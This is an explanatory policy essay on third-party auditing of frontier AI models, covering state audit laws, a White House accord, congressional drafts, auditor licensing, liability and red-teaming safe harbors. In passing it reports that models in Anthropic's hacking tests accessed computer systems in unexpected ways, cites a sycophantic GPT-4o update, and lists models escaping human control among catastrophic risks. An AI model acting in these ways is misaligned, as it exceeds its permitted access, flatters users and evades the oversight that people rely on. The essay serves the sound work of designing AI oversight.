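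The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies each redaction as far as it safely can. The law also lets the developer redact the version that the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive on request. Those officials may therefore have to decide whether to act on an unfavorable report without seeing its most important evidence.

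A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The maximum first penalty is no higher than the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit, and it is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The embarrassment of being the only large developer without an audit will probably be a stronger incentive than the penalty.

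MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the Illinois law closely resembles those of California and New York, apart from its audit requirement. It adds that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis of a de facto national standard. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law required audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

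### California and Virginia start with the auditors

Two other states have started by addressing who may call themselves an auditor. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* groups their laws with Illinois's. The coalition campaigned for such laws, and its staff advised lawmakers in Illinois and testified in California. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

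California passed two laws on September 9, 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor security. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire these organizations. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records the passage of the second law, which creates a register of AI auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition, nobody outside the register may offer or conduct an AI audit.

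Who has to join the register depends on what counts as an audit. SB 813 defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the controls a system needs in order to comply with state law. If the register uses the same definition, a journalist who tests a public chatbot doesn't need to sign up. A broader definition could outlaw the kind of uninvited investigation that exposed the errors in face-analysis software.

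The earlier, far more ambitious versions of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI models for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, and an equally strong one to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it. This seems the better rule, because developers can still cite thorough audits and courts can discount shallow ones.

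### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an AI safety accord on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Both insiders and independent outsiders are to review the controls, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). The White House was considering whether to make the agreement legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

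The accord had no deadlines until the companies met officials on December 3. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

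The order of these steps is a problem because an auditor hired in December may have no minimum standards to audit against until the end of January, and the board committee could hold its first meeting before the auditor has found anything.

The companies did agree on one useful subject for these audits, the controls on how models access computer systems. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should ensure models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". Anthropic's hacking tests had led to such access four times, so auditors could judge the controls against real incidents.

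The pledge may change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already work with outside evaluators. It could matter more at Nvidia and SpaceX, which are not among the five developers METR names as partners in its pilot assessments. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm would gain business from the accreditation she recommends, but she is right that the accord leaves these points open. One signatory could keep its promise by paying an outside auditor for a two-week review of its paperwork, and another could keep the same promise by admitting a team for a year.

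### The proposals in Congress

The House draft would go well beyond the Illinois law. Auditors would judge whether a developer follows the rules and also whether its safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both.

Such a test is very hard to apply. Suppose an auditor expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and thinks it has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 2,000, the expected harm is $50 billion and the model fails. No test available today can reliably distinguish those two probabilities, so the verdict would depend largely on the auditor's judgment. The definition also doesn't account for who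 receives the benefits and who bears the risk. Auditors would do better with the draft's other requirement, that they report specific weaknesses and recommend corrections.

The procedure is stronger than the standard. The auditor would send its report directly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and would have to describe any material limit on its access. Within 30 days of the audit, the developer would report what it had done or planned to do in response, with a signed opinion from the auditor on whether that was enough. The opinion would reveal when a company had made only a token change after a serious finding.

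Under the draft, an auditor who learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to tell the agency, and the developer would have another seven to respond. The agency could also order an extra audit after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. The rules do not cover sycophancy. If they had, an auditor would have had a week to report the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI had already withdrawn it by then. The rules would be more useful for problems that last longer, such as a newly discovered ability that the company does not want to remove.

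Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, such as refusing to hire an auditor. But the public would see less than in Illinois, because the draft exempts audit reports from freedom-of-information requests and does not require anyone to publish them. Outsiders might therefore never know if the agency did nothing about a bad report.

The audit section would also expire three years after becoming law unless Congress renewed it. With the first audit due within a year and others every six months after that, each company would undergo about five audits. Five may be enough to learn whether the system works, but the expiry date gives audit firms little reason to invest in staff and tools they might not need in the fourth year.

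Anthropic proposed looser rules in a confidential bill that it had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web, the bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording after safety advocates objected. Anthropic would be among the companies audited under any such law, so its preference for unlicensed evaluators deserves the same caution as Desai's preference for accredited ones.

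OpenAI has published a federal blueprint that includes third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that audits and other key requirements in the blueprint depend on earlier steps that it doesn't state, although it reads like a list of obligations. The White House deadlines have a similar fault. If Congress requires an audit, someone still has to write the standards and find the auditors.

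### Who could oversee the auditors

Accreditation is the mildest form of oversight. An accreditation body examines an audit firm's staff, methods and rules on conflicts of interest, and confirms that the firm is competent for a certain kind of work. This would help a company that can't tell a serious auditor from a bad one. But accreditation mostly shows that a firm can do good work, and a firm with excellent procedures may still ignore them when a client is in a hurry. In Gujarat, certified auditors still filed many false reports.

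Someone has to re-examine finished audits to catch unsupported opinions. The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do this in 2002, after the collapse of Enron. Each year the board inspects the largest firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and it inspects most others at least every three years. Its inspectors select audits, read the auditor's working papers, and judge whether the evidence supported the opinion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing these companies.

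In 2023, inspectors of financial audits found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower. Still, these auditors were qualified accountants who knew that an inspector might read their files. AI auditors have fewer agreed methods, and without inspection they probably won't do better.

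AI has an advantage here because there would be few audits to inspect. With perhaps ten frontier developers, inspectors could afford to reopen every audit, so smaller penalties would be enough to deter auditors from skipping tests. Suppose an auditor can save $200,000 by skipping some tests. If inspectors reopen one audit in ten and notice the missing tests half the time, the auditor has a 5% chance of being caught, and the penalty must exceed $4 million to make skipping the tests unprofitable. If inspectors reopen every audit, the chance rises to 50%, and the penalty only has to exceed $400,000.

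Another possibility is an industry body, which Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's chair may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could draw on the companies' expertise and change its rules faster than a legislature. American stockbrokers have one, but a government agency supervises it and must approve most of its rules. Without a similar supervisor, an AI industry body would let the audited companies decide how strict their auditors should be. The industry body could reasonably write technical standards while an agency with its own staff inspected the audits.

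### Licensing and the fear of a closed market

Licensing is stricter than accreditation because nobody may do the work without a licence. The case for it is strongest when a law requires the audit. Without licensing, a company that wanted only to satisfy the law would hire the cheapest and least thorough auditor. Auditors also have more at stake than a single client if they can lose their licence.

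The usual objection to licensing is that it protects established firms, and the House draft shows how this could happen. The federal agency could license an applicant only if the applicant's plan was adequate for every category of catastrophic risk the draft lists, from biological weapons to models that escape human control. A specialist such as SecureBio, which concentrates on biology, might not qualify alone. Large professional-services firms could hire a specialist for each category and would find the paperwork easier. If only three firms held licences, developers would have little choice, prices would probably rise, and the agency might hesitate to revoke a licence because doing so could leave companies without an auditor.

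The draft would require the agency to revoke a licence if technological change made the auditor's methods obsolete. That is sensible in principle, but it could deter small firms from entering a field where methods may last only a year or two.

At a hearing on California's AB 1405, reported by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called a register of AI auditors premature because no objective standards existed for judging their quality. The Chamber, which represents businesses that may have to pay for audits, warned that listing auditors anyway would breed distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition called the bill a good first step and compared registered auditors to those who check financial statements. BABL AI, an AI audit firm that could benefit from a register, also announced its support (Werner, 2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment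 Bill*).

The Chamber is right that registration proves little about an auditor's quality, and buyers may mistake it for approval. But complete standards could take years, and a register at least lets the state identify whose work to inspect. A reasonable approach would be to register auditors now, inspect their first audits, and use the results to decide what a licence should require. The licence could then cover only audits required by law, and allow specialists to qualify for one kind of risk at a time. Researchers, journalists and other uninvited testers should not need permission.

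### Legal protection for auditors

People harmed by a model that passed an audit might sue the auditor, even an honest one. The House draft would give licensed auditors near-total immunity if a catastrophic risk materialised in a model they had audited. People could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and only if they had clear and convincing evidence that the auditor's willful misconduct caused it. An auditor would not be liable for carelessly overlooking a known flaw, or for misconduct that caused $2 billion in property damage but hurt nobody.

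Without some protection from liability, the most careful auditors might be the first to decline the work. An auditor that earns $1 million from an audit and faces a 0.1% chance of a $1 billion claim has an expected loss equal to its whole fee. No small non-profit could pay such a claim, and insurers may refuse to cover it.

But immunity this broad removes one of the main reasons to be careful, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to punish negligent auditors. Capping damages at several times the audit fee would be a better compromise. A careless auditor would lose more than it earned, and the agency could still revoke its licence, but a small firm could probably insure itself. An auditor that followed the required methods should not be liable for missing a flaw that nobody knew how to find.

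Uninvited auditors are more likely to face trouble from the company they test. Many companies' terms of service forbid fake accounts and automated queries, two of the audit methods that Sandvig and colleagues described in 2014. Sandvig and other researchers later sued the US government over a computer-crime law that seemed to make such tests illegal. In 2020 a federal court in Washington held that merely breaking a website's terms of service was not a crime under that law. A company can still close a researcher's account or sue the researcher. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on its platform.

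*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith. Deciding who qualifies is difficult because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Clear conditions would help, such as reporting dangerous flaws privately first, avoiding other people's data, and not using a flaw for gain. An independent body should decide disputed cases, since a company embarrassed by a finding is badly placed to judge whether the person who found it acted in good faith.

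Auditors' employees may also need whistleblower protection. The Illinois law forbids developers from retaliating against their own safety staff for reporting serious dangers, but it does not clearly cover an outside auditor's employees. The House draft's whistleblower section extends to independent contractors. An auditor's employee who finds that a developer has hidden a dangerous model, or that their own employer has agreed to overlook it, should be able to tell the regulator without breaking a confidentiality agreement.
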